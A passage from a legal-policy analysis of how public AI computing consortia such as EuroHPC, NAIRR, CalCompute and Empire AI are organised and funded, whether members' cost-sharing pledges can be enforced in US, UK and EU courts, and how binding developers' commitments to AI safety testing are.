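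The joint undertaking owns its largest computers, such as LUMI in Finland and JUPITER in Germany, and pays local organisations to run them. It co-owns some smaller machines with the organisations that host them. A supplier with a contract can sue the joint undertaking in the court named in the contract, and someone without a contract who suffers damage can sue it in the EU's courts. The founding regulation limits members' liability for the joint undertaking's debts to what they have already contributed to its administrative costs, so suppliers can't recover unpaid bills from them.

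The Council has twice expanded EuroHPC's role in AI. In 2024 it allowed the joint undertaking to build "AI factories", which combine a supercomputer suited to AI with technical help for researchers and start-ups. EuroHPC had selected 19 of them by October 2025. In January 2026 the Council added "gigafactories", much larger sites with roughly 100,000 advanced AI processors each. Private partners are to provide most of their funding, so they will probably expect to own much of the equipment and to have more say than the industry associations have now.

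### A programme run by an agency

The US National AI Research Resource is a programme of the National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds research in nearly all fields outside medicine. NSF started it as a pilot in January 2024 with other agencies, companies and non-profits. Researchers apply for computing time, and partners supply it from machines or cloud accounts that they still own.

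Nexus, a supercomputer at Georgia Tech, is one of the machines that will support the programme. NSF contributed $20 million, and at least 90% of the computing capacity will go to researchers across the country through peer-reviewed applications, according to CBS News' *Georgia Tech's new AI supercomputer could help advance medicine*. Under the usual federal grant rules, a university owns the equipment it buys with a grant but must use it for the agreed purpose. Georgia Tech, rather than NSF, would therefore normally have to pay the company that repairs Nexus.

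NSF and its partner agencies decide what the programme does, and the researchers who depend on it have no vote. No statute establishes the programme. The CREATE AI Act (H.R. 2385) would do so. The House Science Committee approved the bill in June 2026, but it still has to pass both chambers. As introduced, it would leave NSF in charge and have the agency choose an outside organisation to run the resource day to day.

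Britain's AI Research Resource works in a similar way. The University of Bristol runs the Isambard-AI supercomputer and the University of Cambridge runs the Dawn supercomputer, while UK Research and Innovation, the public funder, handles most researchers' applications. The government promised UK AISI priority access when it founded the institute. That promise is an arrangement within the state, and ministers can change the order of priority without a vote because the programme has no members.

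### A cluster that California has only planned

SB 53, California's 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, creates a 14-member consortium inside the state's Government Operations Agency to design a public computing cluster called CalCompute. The state has not yet decided who will own the cluster, and the plan takes effect only if the state budget pays for it.

The agency's secretary appoints eight of the members: four from universities and national laboratories, and four technology experts. Leaders of the two houses of the legislature appoint the other six, who represent labour organisations and groups such as consumer advocates and ethicists. The secretary's appointees could therefore outvote the rest. The members must write a report on how the cluster should work, due by 1 January 2027, after which the consortium dissolves. They do not contribute money or machines.

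The law directs the consortium to try to place CalCompute within the University of California. If it succeeds, the university would presumably own the cluster and be legally responsible for it. Until then, suppliers have no one to contract with for the cluster.

### A partnership without a published charter

The White House announced the Southeast Regional Superintelligence Computing Consortium on 8 October 2026. Its members have committed to pool resources to build and share computing infrastructure for research, according to Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt among founding members of Southeast Regional SI Computing Consortium* (2026). *UK partners with regional universities in super intelligence computing consortium* (Gregory, 2026), where "UK" means the University of Kentucky, lists 15 founding universities in ten states.

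No founding document appears to be public. The announcements from Vanderbilt, Kentucky and Arkansas mention no charter, membership agreement, board, voting rule or owner for any future machine. Albertson (2026) reports in *U of A Joins Consortium to Power Computing and Research* that the members have together invested about $1 billion in AI capabilities, but the universities had already spent or committed that money individually, not through a common fund.

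The universities may have signed an agreement privately, or they may still be negotiating. For now, each university presumably keeps its own machines, and anyone who wants to sell equipment for the project needs a contract with a particular university. Fourteen of the 15 are public, so the choice of university affects what a seller can do if it isn't paid. Alabama's constitution, for instance, forbids lawsuits against the state, and Alabama's courts have applied that rule to state universities. Vanderbilt, the only private university in the group, has no such protection.

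NSF has invited states and regions to set up AI infrastructure hubs that can share capacity with the National AI Research Resource. Applying for public money would probably force the members to choose a structure, because an agency making a grant needs a legal person to receive the money and account for it. Universities that apply together usually nominate one university, which then signs separate agreements with the others.

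The table compares the arrangements as of December 2026.

| Consortium | Legal form | Who decides | Who owns the machines | Whom a supplier can sue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Consortium | Agreements with NIST | NIST | Each member owns its own | The member that placed the order |
| Empire AI | Non-profit corporation | Its board | The corporation can own them | The corporation |
| EuroHPC | Body with legal personality under an EU regulation | A board of the Union and participating states | EuroHPC, sometimes with the host | EuroHPC |
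| US National AI Research Resource | Agency programme | NSF and partner agencies | The universities, agencies and companies that supply them | Normally the supplier's own customer |
| UK AI Research Resource | Government programme | Ministers and the public funder | The host universities run them | Normally the host university |
| CalCompute | Planning group inside a state agency | 14 appointed members, on the plan only | Nobody yet | Nobody yet, for the cluster |
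| Southeast consortium | Announced partnership | No published rule | Each university, as far as is known | The university that placed the order |

### Why a US agency cannot copy Empire AI

The US centre could not, on its own initiative, set up a company like Empire AI to own its test cluster. Under section 9102 of Title 31 of the US Code, a federal agency may establish or acquire a corporation "to act as an agency" only if a law specifically authorises it. Congress passed the original rule in 1945, after federal agencies had created dozens of corporations that spent public money with little supervision.

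The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone companies, told an association of those companies to create two non-profit corporations to run subsidies for internet connections in schools, libraries and rural clinics. In 1998, Congress's audit office, now called the Government Accountability Office, concluded that the FCC had broken the rule even though a private association had signed the incorporation papers. The FCC then merged the two corporations into another company that already ran related subsidies. NIST would face the same objection if it asked a friendly university to incorporate a testing company to do NIST's work under NIST's direction.

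NIST's broad contracting power does not allow it to establish or acquire a corporation, because section 9102 requires specific permission. The rule covers only those two acts, so the centre could probably buy time on a cluster that universities had founded for their own purposes, or pay a membership fee, provided that its appropriation covered the cost and the company did not become an arm of NIST.

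Putting a federal official on the company's board raises a separate difficulty, because a director has to act in the company's interest and an official in the government's. Until the Office of Government Ethics created an exemption in 2013, federal conflict-of-interest rules generally prevented officials from serving on a non-profit's board as part of their jobs without a waiver or statutory permission. The exemption makes it easier for the centre to have an official on the board, but does not authorise it to create the company.

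### Advice from a group of outsiders

Even a consortium with no company members can break federal law if an agency uses it as an unofficial advisory panel. The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 generally covers any group that an agency sets up or uses to get collective advice, if at least one member is not a federal employee. The agency must file a charter, choose a fairly balanced membership, announce meetings in advance and normally open them to the public. A federal official must approve the agenda and attend.

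In the early 1990s the US Fish and Wildlife Service asked a panel of scientists whether the Alabama sturgeon was endangered, but it did not follow these rules. A coalition of businesses and river users sued, and in 1994 a federal appeals court upheld an order barring the agency from using the panel's report. The court thought the agency would have no reason to obey the statute next time if it could use the report.

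The Act does not cover groups whose work is mainly operational or groups whose members give only individual opinions. Members of the NIST consortium who write software to measure jailbreaking are doing operational work. If NIST asked the same members to agree on which biological risks its next guidance should cover, that would look much more like a request for collective advice. NIST has published no records of the consortium's meetings, which it would normally have to make available if the Act applied.

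The Genesis Mission Consortium comes closer to breaching the requirements for balanced membership and open meetings. The Department of Energy set it up in February 2026 to bring companies into its programme on AI for science, and it operates partly through working groups. Eleven companies have promised it AI tools and computing credits worth $2.4 billion, including $1 billion from Nvidia, according to FedScoop's *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits*. If a working group dominated by those companies recommended which computers the department should buy, a competitor could reasonably complain that the group's membership was unbalanced and its meetings were closed.

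### Handing decisions to private parties

A public body also has to make any decisions that bind other people itself. In 1936 the US Supreme Court struck down a law under which most coal producers could fix wages and hours for the rest, because it let private companies regulate their competitors. Consumers' Research, a non-profit, later argued that the FCC had let the private company that runs its subsidies decide how much telephone companies must pay. In June 2025 the Court disagreed by six votes to three, because the company only prepared estimates and the FCC made the decisions.

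Current testing arrangements do not violate this rule, because developers join them voluntarily and a bad result imposes no legal duty. A problem would arise if Congress prohibited the release of any model that had failed a consortium's test, because OpenAI and Google could then sit on a task group that set the pass mark for a smaller rival. To comply with the rule, a federal agency would have to be free to reject the task group's proposals and set the pass mark itself.

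The European Union has a similar rule, known as the *Meroni* rule. An EU institution may delegate clearly defined tasks that it can supervise, but not a wide discretion to make policy. The rule comes from a case about the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the EU. Its executive had let two private-law bodies run a scheme to even out scrap metal prices and calculate how much each steelmaker had to pay. Meroni, an Italian steel company, challenged its bill, and in 1958 the European Court of Justice annulled the decision that enforced it.

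The court relaxed the rule slightly in 2014, when it upheld the EU securities regulator's power to ban short selling (betting that share prices will fall) in emergencies. The UK had argued that the regulator had too much discretion, but the judges found that the legislation set precise conditions and that courts could review any ban.

Under the AI Act, the Commission may appoint independent experts to evaluate a general-purpose model on its behalf, and a consortium's members could presumably do that work. But the Commission cannot let them decide whether the developer must withdraw the model.

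EuroHPC raises fewer *Meroni* problems, because it mainly buys machines and awards money under rules that the Council has set. It is more open to challenge under the principle of conferral, because the treaty provision behind it allows joint undertakings for carrying out the Union's research and technological development programmes. A supercomputer for university scientists clearly qualifies, but a gigafactory that sold most of its computing time to companies for ordinary commercial use would be harder to describe as research. Its supporters could answer that training a new model is technological development.

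### What a British ministry may join

Britain has no equivalent of section 9102, and ministers can use the Crown's common-law power to form or join a company. Diamond Light Source, a laboratory in Oxfordshire that produces intense X-rays for research, is a company owned 86% by the government, through its research funder, and 14% by the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity. The company owns and runs the machine, and suppliers contract with it. UK AISI's parent department could form a company for a test cluster in much the same way, with a developer or a foreign government as the smaller shareholder.

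The obstacles are mostly administrative. The department would need Treasury approval for an unusual project, and Cabinet Office approval to create a new public body. If it promised to cover the company's losses, it would normally have to notify Parliament of a large or unusual liability and wait 14 sitting days before committing itself. The Treasury would also consider how official statisticians were likely to classify the company. If the government controlled it, the company's borrowing would count towards the national debt.

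These approvals are internal rules, so failing to get one would not usually make the company invalid. But a partner that knew the Treasury had refused consent would find it hard to argue later that the official who signed had authority. A statutory body would have to check its own Act first, since a joint venture beyond its powers may be void.

### Protection for companies that join

Competing developers that pool test results can break antitrust law by exchanging information. The US National Cooperative Research and Production Act reduces this risk. It requires courts to weigh a joint research venture's benefits against its harm to competition, instead of treating the venture as automatically illegal. If the members notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission within 90 days of signing, a successful claimant can recover only its actual loss, plus interest and legal costs,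 instead of the usual three times its loss.

The Act covers research, testing and the exchange of research information. It does not protect members that exchange prices or sales figures the research does not require. Five developers could build a common test for jailbreaking under the Act. If they also agreed that none of them would release a model before the others were ready, a court would probably treat that as a restriction on competition outside the research. An institute's presence would not change this unless a statute gave the institute power to approve such a delay.

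### The proposal for a National AI Laboratory

In *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy non-profit, proposes that the US centre's parent department, the Department of Commerce, sponsor a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC). An FFRDC is a research organisation that a university, non-profit or company runs under a long-term contract with an agency, as Caltech runs NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. The new laboratory would evaluate models, develop standards and advise on export controls, giving the department a larger testing body without creating a corporation.

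The main argument for an outside operator is that it could pay more than a federal agency can. AI companies often pay people with new doctorates twice the government's usual pay cap, and they pay senior researchers five times the cap or more. The federation also expects the freedom to publish to attract researchers who would not join the civil service.

The plan avoids section 9102 if Commerce hires an organisation that already exists. NIST announced its plan for a cybersecurity research centre in April 2013 and, 17 months later, used the general rules on buying goods and services to hire MITRE, an existing organisation, to run it. If Commerce found no suitable operator and arranged for someone to incorporate one, it would repeat the FCC's mistake. The Department of Homeland Security had a safer legal basis for its own centres because Congress had authorised them in 2002.

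The laboratory would also cause fewer problems under the Federal Advisory Committee Act. In 1990 a federal appeals court held that the Act did not cover an expert panel that a contractor had assembled and managed for the Food and Drug Administration. The limits on delegating government power to private parties would still apply, so the operator could test a model and recommend an export restriction, but a Commerce official would have to impose it.

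Federal purchasing rules would require Commerce to show that no existing source can meet its needs, publish three notices over 90 days and have the White House budget office review the plan. The operator would also have to be free of conflicts of interest, which could exclude an evaluator that takes money from the developers it tests. The agreement could last no more than five years, although Commerce could renew it.

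The hardest requirement to meet may be that existing sources are inadequate. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute works on AI for the military, several national laboratories use AI in science, and MITRE already runs a centre for NIST. The Federation of American Scientists argues that none of them does the broad evaluation of models that Commerce needs. An official could still object that widening MITRE's contract might be quicker than founding a laboratory.

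Commerce must also have enough in-house expertise to judge the laboratory's work, and the proposal gives that job to the US centre. The proposal compares the size of a full laboratory to that of the Software Engineering Institute, which has about 700 staff and $130 million a year, 13 times the US centre's reported budget. A centre that small could check individual reports but would struggle to challenge the laboratory's choice of what to study. The proposal's smaller version, with dozens of staff and a few tens of millions of dollars a year, would be easier to supervise and could start sooner.

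The laboratory would still need appropriations, and it would have no more power than NIST to demand a model from a developer. It would not be a consortium, because Commerce would set its goals, and universities and companies could work with it under contract but would have no vote. Consortium members who want joint control need their own company or a statute. The proposal mentions a charitable NIST foundation that could accept private money, but Congress would have to authorise it.

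This model leaves much unsettled. For example, Argonne National Laboratory, which a University of Chicago company runs for the Department of Energy, wants to build a centre with 100,000 processors and expects the first phase alone to need at least $6 billion in private finance, according to Smith (2026), in *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center*. In July 2026 it asked outsiders how a consortium of universities and medical centres might be structured to use the centre.

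## Can a consortium member be made to pay its share?

A consortium member that signed a valid agreement may still fail to pay. The other members then have to find a court that can hear their claim, and the agreement may commit the member to less than they thought. If the member is a government, its legislature may not have approved the money.

### What members have promised

A cost-sharing commitment is a member's promise to supply part of what a joint project needs. Some members promise money, and others promise in-kind contributions, such as equipment, staff time or credits for computing time in a cloud company's data centres. In-kind promises are harder to enforce because the parties may disagree about what the missing contribution was worth.

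EuroHPC's members have made the largest promises. The 2021 founding regulation, available on EUR-Lex, offered up to €3.08 billion from the EU if the participating states at least matched it. It also required private members to contribute at least €900 million. *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* raised the EU's ceiling to €4.12 billion, again if the states matched it.

The European Court of Auditors, which checks the EU's accounts, compared the targets in force at the end of 2024 with what members had supplied or reported by then:

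| Member | Target | Supplied or reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | €3,151 million | €915 million | 29% |
| Participating states | €2,989 million | €140 million | 5% |
| Private members | €900 million | €2.8 million | 0.3% |

These figures do not prove that the states broke their promises. The auditors found that, under an earlier programme, states reported their costs only after projects finished, so their contributions appeared late.

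The private members' shortfall is more serious, and EuroHPC's financing rules partly explain it. If a company spends €10 million on a research project and gets €7 million back in grants, the remaining €3 million counts as its contribution. A company can contribute only if EuroHPC funds projects that leave it with costs of its own, and according to the auditors, only about 30% of EuroHPC's grant activity allowed this. Private members had also missed the previous target, supplying €18.4 million of a promised €420 million, according to Science|Business' *Joint undertakings have mixed success securing private resources*. In 2024 EuroHPC told its governing board that the €900 million target could not be met and needed revision.

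Empire AI's members have promised less, and their money comes from more varied sources. *Hochul launches Empire AI initiative to drive groundbreaking research in New York* (2024) lists New York State's original share as $275 million, made up of a $250 million capital grant and $25 million for the state university system, SUNY, over ten years. The University of Rochester put all public and private commitments at over $400 million. A 2025 expansion added $165 million, with $90 million from the state, $25 million from SUNY and $50 million from new members, according to StateScoop. By August 2026 the total was more than $500 million, according to SUNY's *Governor Hochul Announces Empire AI Beta Fully Online* (2026).

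The Simons Foundation's $7 million of computer equipment was one of the safest contributions, because a donor cannot default on equipment it has already delivered. Newsday credited the equipment with getting Empire AI running within six months. The SUNY money, about $2.5 million a year from each package, is less certain. New York's constitution allows the state to pay out money only under an appropriation, which lapses after two years, so ten years of payments depend on several future budgets.

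The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) leads the Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems act as their makers intend. AISI reports that the project began in July 2025 with over £15 million and that another £12 million brought the total to £27 million. OpenAI promised £5.6 million of this, according to the UK government's announcement, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

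Amazon Web Services (AWS) offered "up to £5 million" in cloud computing credits, according to the UK government. "Up to" sets a maximum but no minimum, so AWS would have kept its promise even if researchers had asked for only £1 million. If a backer left the project, UK AISI could award fewer new grants, but whoever had signed the existing grants would still owe the researchers their money.

### What EuroHPC can do about a default

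When a member fails to pay its financial contribution, EuroHPC's executive director must notify it in writing and set a reasonable deadline. If it still does not pay, the governing board meets to decide whether to expel it or take other measures. The member loses its votes until it pays. Neither EuroHPC nor the other members have to cover the unpaid amount.

Losing votes penalizes a state that wants a say in where the next supercomputer goes, but not the private members, which attend board meetings as observers and have no votes. The default procedure may not apply to private members at all, because it covers financial contributions and theirs are in kind. The regulation also places the €900 million duty on them together, without dividing it, so a claimant would struggle to show how much any one member owed.

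The European Commission has a stronger power. If the states or private members fail to contribute, pay only part or pay late, the Commission may reduce, suspend or end the EU's own contribution, or start winding EuroHPC up. Using this power would be awkward because it would hurt the members that had paid as well as the one that had not. The Commission must still allow members to recover eligible costs they incurred before EuroHPC received notice of the decision.

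Some of the commitments states make to EuroHPC are also firmer than others. Each year a state tells EuroHPC how much it expects to spend on research grants, but this commitment is "indicative" under the regulation, and the state can veto the use of its money for its own applicants. A state that wants to host a supercomputer must provide a document proving its commitment to pay the share of the lifetime cost that the EU does not cover. EuroHPC also signs a hosting agreement with the local organisation that will run the machine. It could sue that organisation under the agreement, but its claim against the state would be less direct.

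A member can leave EuroHPC on six months' notice, but it remains responsible for obligations that EuroHPC approved or incurred before the notice. A state therefore could not escape its share of a machine's cost by resigning after EuroHPC had ordered the machine.

The Council wrote firmer rules for AI gigafactories. The EU pays up to 17% of the capital cost of the computing equipment, one or more states must at least match that, and the private consortium pays the rest and all the running costs. States must commit their money before EuroHPC invites bids. The hosting agreement must give the EU's Court of Justice jurisdiction over disputes, so a consortium that stopped paying would face a contract claim there.

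### Why nobody owes CalCompute money yet

California passed a law for its planned public computing cluster, CalCompute, without funding it. Until the legislature appropriates the money, the state has no duty to appoint the planning group, and nobody could sue the state for missing the group's report deadline. This lets legislators approve a policy without deciding whether the state can afford it.

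Funding the planning group would not oblige the state to build anything either. The cluster would need a much larger appropriation, and legislators cannot force their successors to vote for it. California's constitution also generally stops the legislature from creating debts above $300,000 without voter approval. State agencies usually stay within this limit by making each year's payment under a long contract depend on that year's budget. A company selling processors to CalCompute should expect the same condition and try to get paid on delivery.

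### What a US agency may promise

Federal officials face stricter limits. The Anti-Deficiency Act forbids them to spend or commit more than an appropriation contains. It also forbids them to commit the government to pay before Congress has appropriated the money, unless another law allows it. Congress began passing these rules in the nineteenth century because agencies would sign contracts they could not afford and then ask Congress to pay. An official who knowingly and wilfully breaks them commits a crime and risks a fine of up to $5,000 and two years in prison. Nobody appears to have gone to prison for it, but agencies must report violations to the President and Congress, and officials can lose their jobs.

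Under the Act, an agency normally can't promise to cover whatever the other consortium members fail to pay, because it could not know the cost when it signed. It also generally can't accept volunteer services except in emergencies, so a company that wants to lend engineers to a federal test team needs an agreement under a statute that permits this, such as a CRADA.

An appropriation's limits on purpose and time also apply. NIST may not rent processors with money Congress gave it to repair laboratories. A one-year appropriation may pay only for that year's genuine needs, so an agency usually cannot use money provided for 2027 to buy computing time it expects to need in 2029.

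Congress can relax the time limit, and it usually lets NIST keep money in its main research account until it is spent, which makes longer projects easier. With a grant, the agency meets its need when it makes the award, even if the university does the work over three years, so it can set aside the whole cost at the start. Its partner is then much safer than one that has received a third of the money and a promise to seek the rest.

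If an agency cannot set the money aside, it usually adds that its payments are "subject to the availability of funds". The US Supreme Court has read such clauses narrowly, so they do not let an agency stop paying whenever money is short.

### When the government must still pay

The Cherokee Nation and the Shoshone-Paiute Tribes agreed with the Indian Health Service, a federal agency, to run health services that the government would otherwise have provided. A statute required the government to pay their administrative costs as well as the cost of care, and the agreements made payment subject to the availability of appropriations. In the mid-1990s the agency paid only part of the administrative costs, arguing that Congress had not given it enough to pay in full and still run its other programmes.

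In *Cherokee Nation v. Leavitt* (2005), all eight justices who took part ruled for the tribes. Congress had given the agency well over $1 billion a year, many times what the tribes claimed, and had not legally reserved the money for anything else. Funds were therefore available, even though the agency wanted to spend them differently. A private company with an ordinary supply contract could have enforced it in those circumstances, and the Court saw no reason to treat the tribes worse.

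*Salazar v. Ramah Navajo Chapter* (2012) was a harder case because Congress had capped what another agency, the Bureau of Indian Affairs, could spend on such costs. The cap covered between 77% and 92% of the total owed to the tribes. The Bureau divided the money among them, paying each less than its contract required. The Court held, 5–4, that each tribe could recover the full amount. The appropriation was large enough to pay any one tribe's contract, and a contractor that is one of many cannot be expected to track how an agency divides its money.

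Chief Justice Roberts, dissenting, would have applied the cap and the availability clause as written. Once the agency had spent the capped sum, he reasoned, nothing remained available for the other tribes. The majority answered that the agency still could not exceed the cap, but the tribes could obtain judgments that the government would pay from the Judgment Fund, a permanent appropriation for court awards.

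The two rulings help a consortium partner only if Congress has provided enough money that the agency could lawfully have used to pay it. If Congress appropriates nothing for AI testing, an availability clause defeats the claim. A partner also has a weaker claim if Congress appropriates a fixed sum for one named project, because the Court expects a sole contractor to know of a spending limit on its own project. If the law provided $6 million "for the test cluster", the cluster's operator probably could not recover $10 million.

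The tribes also had a statute that required full payment under their agreements and treated those agreements as binding contracts. A university with a research award may first have to persuade a court that the award is a contract.

### Which US court would hear the claim?

The Tucker Act of 1887 allows the Court of Federal Claims to hear claims for money under contracts with the federal government. Federal district courts can hear such claims only up to $10,000. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, district courts can set aside unlawful agency decisions but cannot award damages.

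The Department of Agriculture signed a cost-share agreement with Rick's Mushroom Service, a Pennsylvania company, to pay part of the cost of a facility for handling used mushroom compost. After neighbours sued the company over pollution, it blamed the facility's design and sued the government in the Court of Federal Claims to recover its losses.

In 2008 the Federal Circuit, the appeals court above the Court of Federal Claims, upheld the dismissal of Rick's claim. The government had helped pay for the company's own facility and had bought nothing for itself, so the law on disputes over government purchases did not apply. The judges also found that the agreement gave the company no right to money damages. That finding should worry consortium members, but Rick's sought compensation for losses far beyond the agreed share of building costs. A member claiming an instalment that the agency had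 expressly promised would have a better case.

St. Bernard Parish, a local government in Louisiana, made that kind of claim. After Hurricane Katrina, it signed a cooperative agreement under which the Department of Agriculture would reimburse it up to about $4.3 million for clearing sediment from a bayou. The two sides disagreed about how much the department owed, and the parish sued. The Court of Federal Claims dismissed the lawsuit because it concluded that the government had received nothing in return for its promise. A contract requires such an exchange, which lawyers call consideration.

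The Federal Circuit upheld the dismissal in 2019 for another reason. Congress had created a special appeal process for Department of Agriculture decisions, ending in a district court, so the parish had sued in the wrong court. The judges did not decide whether the cooperative agreement was a contract. In 2021, in a case about a flooded Indiana hospital, the court accepted that a disaster-relief grant could be a contract.

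A consortium operator can draft its agreement to reduce doubt about whether a federal agency can be made to pay its share. If the agreement gives the agency a fixed share of the cluster's running time, the government clearly gets something for its money. The agreement can also state what the agency must pay if it leaves early.

### What the 2025 orders changed

The question of which court should hear grant disputes became urgent in 2025, when the Trump administration ended thousands of grants. In *Department of Education v. California*, eight states challenged the cancellation of teacher-training grants in a Massachusetts district court, which temporarily ordered the department to keep paying. In April the Supreme Court suspended that order by five votes to four. The majority thought the states were probably trying to enforce a contractual obligation to pay money, and such claims belong in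 the Court of Federal Claims.

In August 2025 the Supreme Court split a grant dispute between a district court and the Court of Federal Claims in *National Institutes of Health v. American Public Health Association*. The agency, which funds medical research, had cancelled about $783 million of grants under new policy guidance. Four justices would have left the whole dispute in the district court, and four would have removed all of it. Justice Barrett cast the deciding vote, concluding that the district court could review the guidance but that claims about the cancelled grants probably belonged in the Court of Federal Claims.

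If the National Science Foundation adopted a policy against funding AI safety tests and cancelled a university's award under it, the university would have to challenge the policy in a district court and claim its money in the Court of Federal Claims. But a federal statute bars the Court of Federal Claims from hearing a claim while another court is considering a lawsuit over substantially the same facts. The university might have to file in the Court of Federal Claims first, or wait for the district court case to end and risk missing the six-year time limit.

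Both Supreme Court orders were emergency rulings, which gave the justices' view of who would probably win but did not finally settle the law. Lower courts have nonetheless followed the division. In September 2025 a Massachusetts judge ruled for Harvard on its claim that the government had cut its grants to punish its speech, but held that she could not hear its separate argument that the terminations were arbitrary. In January 2026 the federal appeals court in Boston upheld a ruling against an NIH policy that capped payments for universities' overheads, because the universities were challenging a general rule and not asking for money under particular grants.

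Winning the right to sue in the Court of Federal Claims may not bring much money. The court can generally award damages but cannot order an agency to revive a project. Federal grant rules let an agency end an award that no longer serves the agency's priorities, as far as the law permits. If a court found that the agency had used this power lawfully, the university would recover the costs it was entitled to charge before the termination, plus some closing costs, but not the rest of the award.

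### Suing a UK department

A British claimant has fewer courts to choose between. Under the Crown Proceedings Act 1947, it can sue a department for a debt or damages, usually in the High Court if the sum is large. The court can declare what the department owes but cannot order it to perform the contract. The Act requires the department to pay a judgment, but the claimant can't send bailiffs to seize the department's computers.

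The claimant still needs a binding promise, and English law, like American law, generally treats a promise as binding only if something is given in return. A department that gives money to a research cluster and receives nothing may have made a conditional gift, which a court might not enforce as a contract. The parties can avoid this by signing a deed, a formal document that binds the signer even if nothing is given in return. If there is no contract, the recipient can ask for judicial review of the decision to withdraw the money, but that usually leads to a new decision and seldom to damages.

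Britain has no equivalent of the US Anti-Deficiency Act, under which an official can be prosecuted for overcommitting the budget, but Parliament can still refuse to provide the money. In the 1860s Joseph Churchward had a contract to carry mail across the English Channel, to be paid from money provided by Parliament. Parliament expressly refused to provide any for him, and in 1865 the court rejected his claim. Later judges have read the decision as depending on both the contract's payment term and Parliament's express refusal. The High Court of Australia held in 1934 that a government contract can bind before money has been appropriated, although the government needs an appropriation before it can pay. A department that has merely overspent would therefore have to ask Parliament for more money and could not use the shortage as a defence.

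### Three promises of $10 million

Suppose a non-profit laboratory wants to build a $30 million cluster for testing AI models. A US agency, a UK department and a software company each sign a separate agreement to contribute $10 million, half at once and half when the processors arrive a year later. Each will receive a third of the computing time. The laboratory orders the machine, and six months later one of the three withdraws. The laboratory is now $5 million short but still owes its supplier the full price. The other two members do not have to make up the difference, because neither promised to.

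If the US agency withdraws, the result depends first on whether Congress has provided money that the agency could use for the second payment. If it hasn't, the laboratory has no claim, because the agency's agreement has an availability clause. If the agency has a large, unrestricted research budget and has simply chosen other projects, *Cherokee Nation* supports the laboratory. The laboratory would sue in the Court of Federal Claims and point to its own promise of running time as proof of a contract. The agency would probably reply that it had lawfully ended the award because the award no longer served its priorities. The laboratory might then recover only its allowable costs. If the agency had set aside the full $10 million when it signed, a smaller budget the following year would not have been a reason to stop, though the agency could still have tried to end the award.

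The UK department would find it harder to leave. Its agreement is a contract under English law with no availability clause, and a new minister's preference for other projects is no defence. The laboratory could sue in the High Court, but it might not recover all $5 million, because it no longer has to give the department a third of the running time. If it borrowed the missing money, completed the cluster and sold that time for $3 million, its loss would be $2 million plus the cost of borrowing. If the department refused to pay after the processors had arrived, it would owe the whole $5 million, because the payment would then be a debt due. If the department had signed only a memorandum of understanding, the laboratory would probably recover nothing.

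The laboratory would calculate its claim against the company in much the same way and bring it in whichever court their agreement names. It should first check whether the agreement lets the company leave on short notice and whether it limits damages, since the NIST consortium's agreement has both terms. If the company had promised computing credits instead of money, the laboratory would claim the cost of buying similar computing elsewhere, and the two sides might argue over whether to use the company's list price or the lower price that large customers pay.

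The company can also become insolvent, and then even a strong claim might recover only a few cents on the dollar. The laboratory could have protected itself by asking the company's bank to guarantee the second payment. It could not realistically get such a guarantee from the US agency, so to limit the risk from that member it would do better to order the processors in stages, paying for each stage with money already in its account.

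## Can a developer or an institute be held to a promise to test?

A testing commitment is a developer's promise to give an institute access to a model, or an institute's promise to evaluate one. Courts find such promises harder to enforce than promises to pay money. If a consortium member fails to pay $5 million, a judge can work out what it owes, but it is much harder to calculate the loss from two weeks of tests that never happened. Many testing commitments are also public pledges or statements of intent, so they may not be contracts.

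Companies' public pledges are the weakest commitments. Signed agreements with an institute may be stronger, depending on their wording. The strongest duties come from the EU's AI Act, which applies whether or not a developer has promised anything.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, xAI and OpenAI signed a document titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which Trump posted online as the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*.

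Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* reproduces much of the text, in which each company commits to four layers of control. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they hack other systems. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it again. A committee of independent directors receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

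None of these commitments gives a government institute access to a model. A company could hire a private auditor, stop working with the US centre and still meet its commitments. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not provide for a government-appointed auditor or a single testing method, so each company can choose who examines it and how.

OpenAI has acted on its promise. In November 2026 it signed agreements with four outside evaluators, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, and said the work supported its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Depending on the project, the evaluators can see unreleased models, source code and training data. If these agreements are contracts, an evaluator could sue OpenAI for refusing access it had promised, but might hesitate because it needs the company's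 cooperation for its next study. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) described the relationship between evaluators and AI companies as lopsided, with potential conflicts of interest.

A lawsuit over the accord itself would probably fail. American courts generally enforce a promise as a contract only if the parties intended to be bound, exchanged something of value and used reasonably definite terms. Trump called the accord morally binding, the companies received nothing specific in return, and "robust internal controls" is hard to measure. Courts sometimes enforce a promise without an exchange if someone reasonably relied on it and suffered a loss, but few people could show they relied on this one.

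Even if the accord were a contract, members of the public would face a further obstacle because they did not sign it. In 2011 the US Supreme Court refused to let a California county sue drug companies for breaking price limits in their agreements with the federal government. The county's clinics benefited from the limits, but Congress had left enforcement to the government.

A company that abandoned the accord would therefore face embarrassment but probably no legal penalty. Its withdrawal would also make legislation more likely, and the signatories have already accepted that it "may make sense" to turn the four layers into law over time.

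### Executive Order 14409 and its unpublished framework

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Section 3 directs officials to design a voluntary framework through which developers can give the government access to certain advanced models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The 30 days may therefore end well before the public can use the model.

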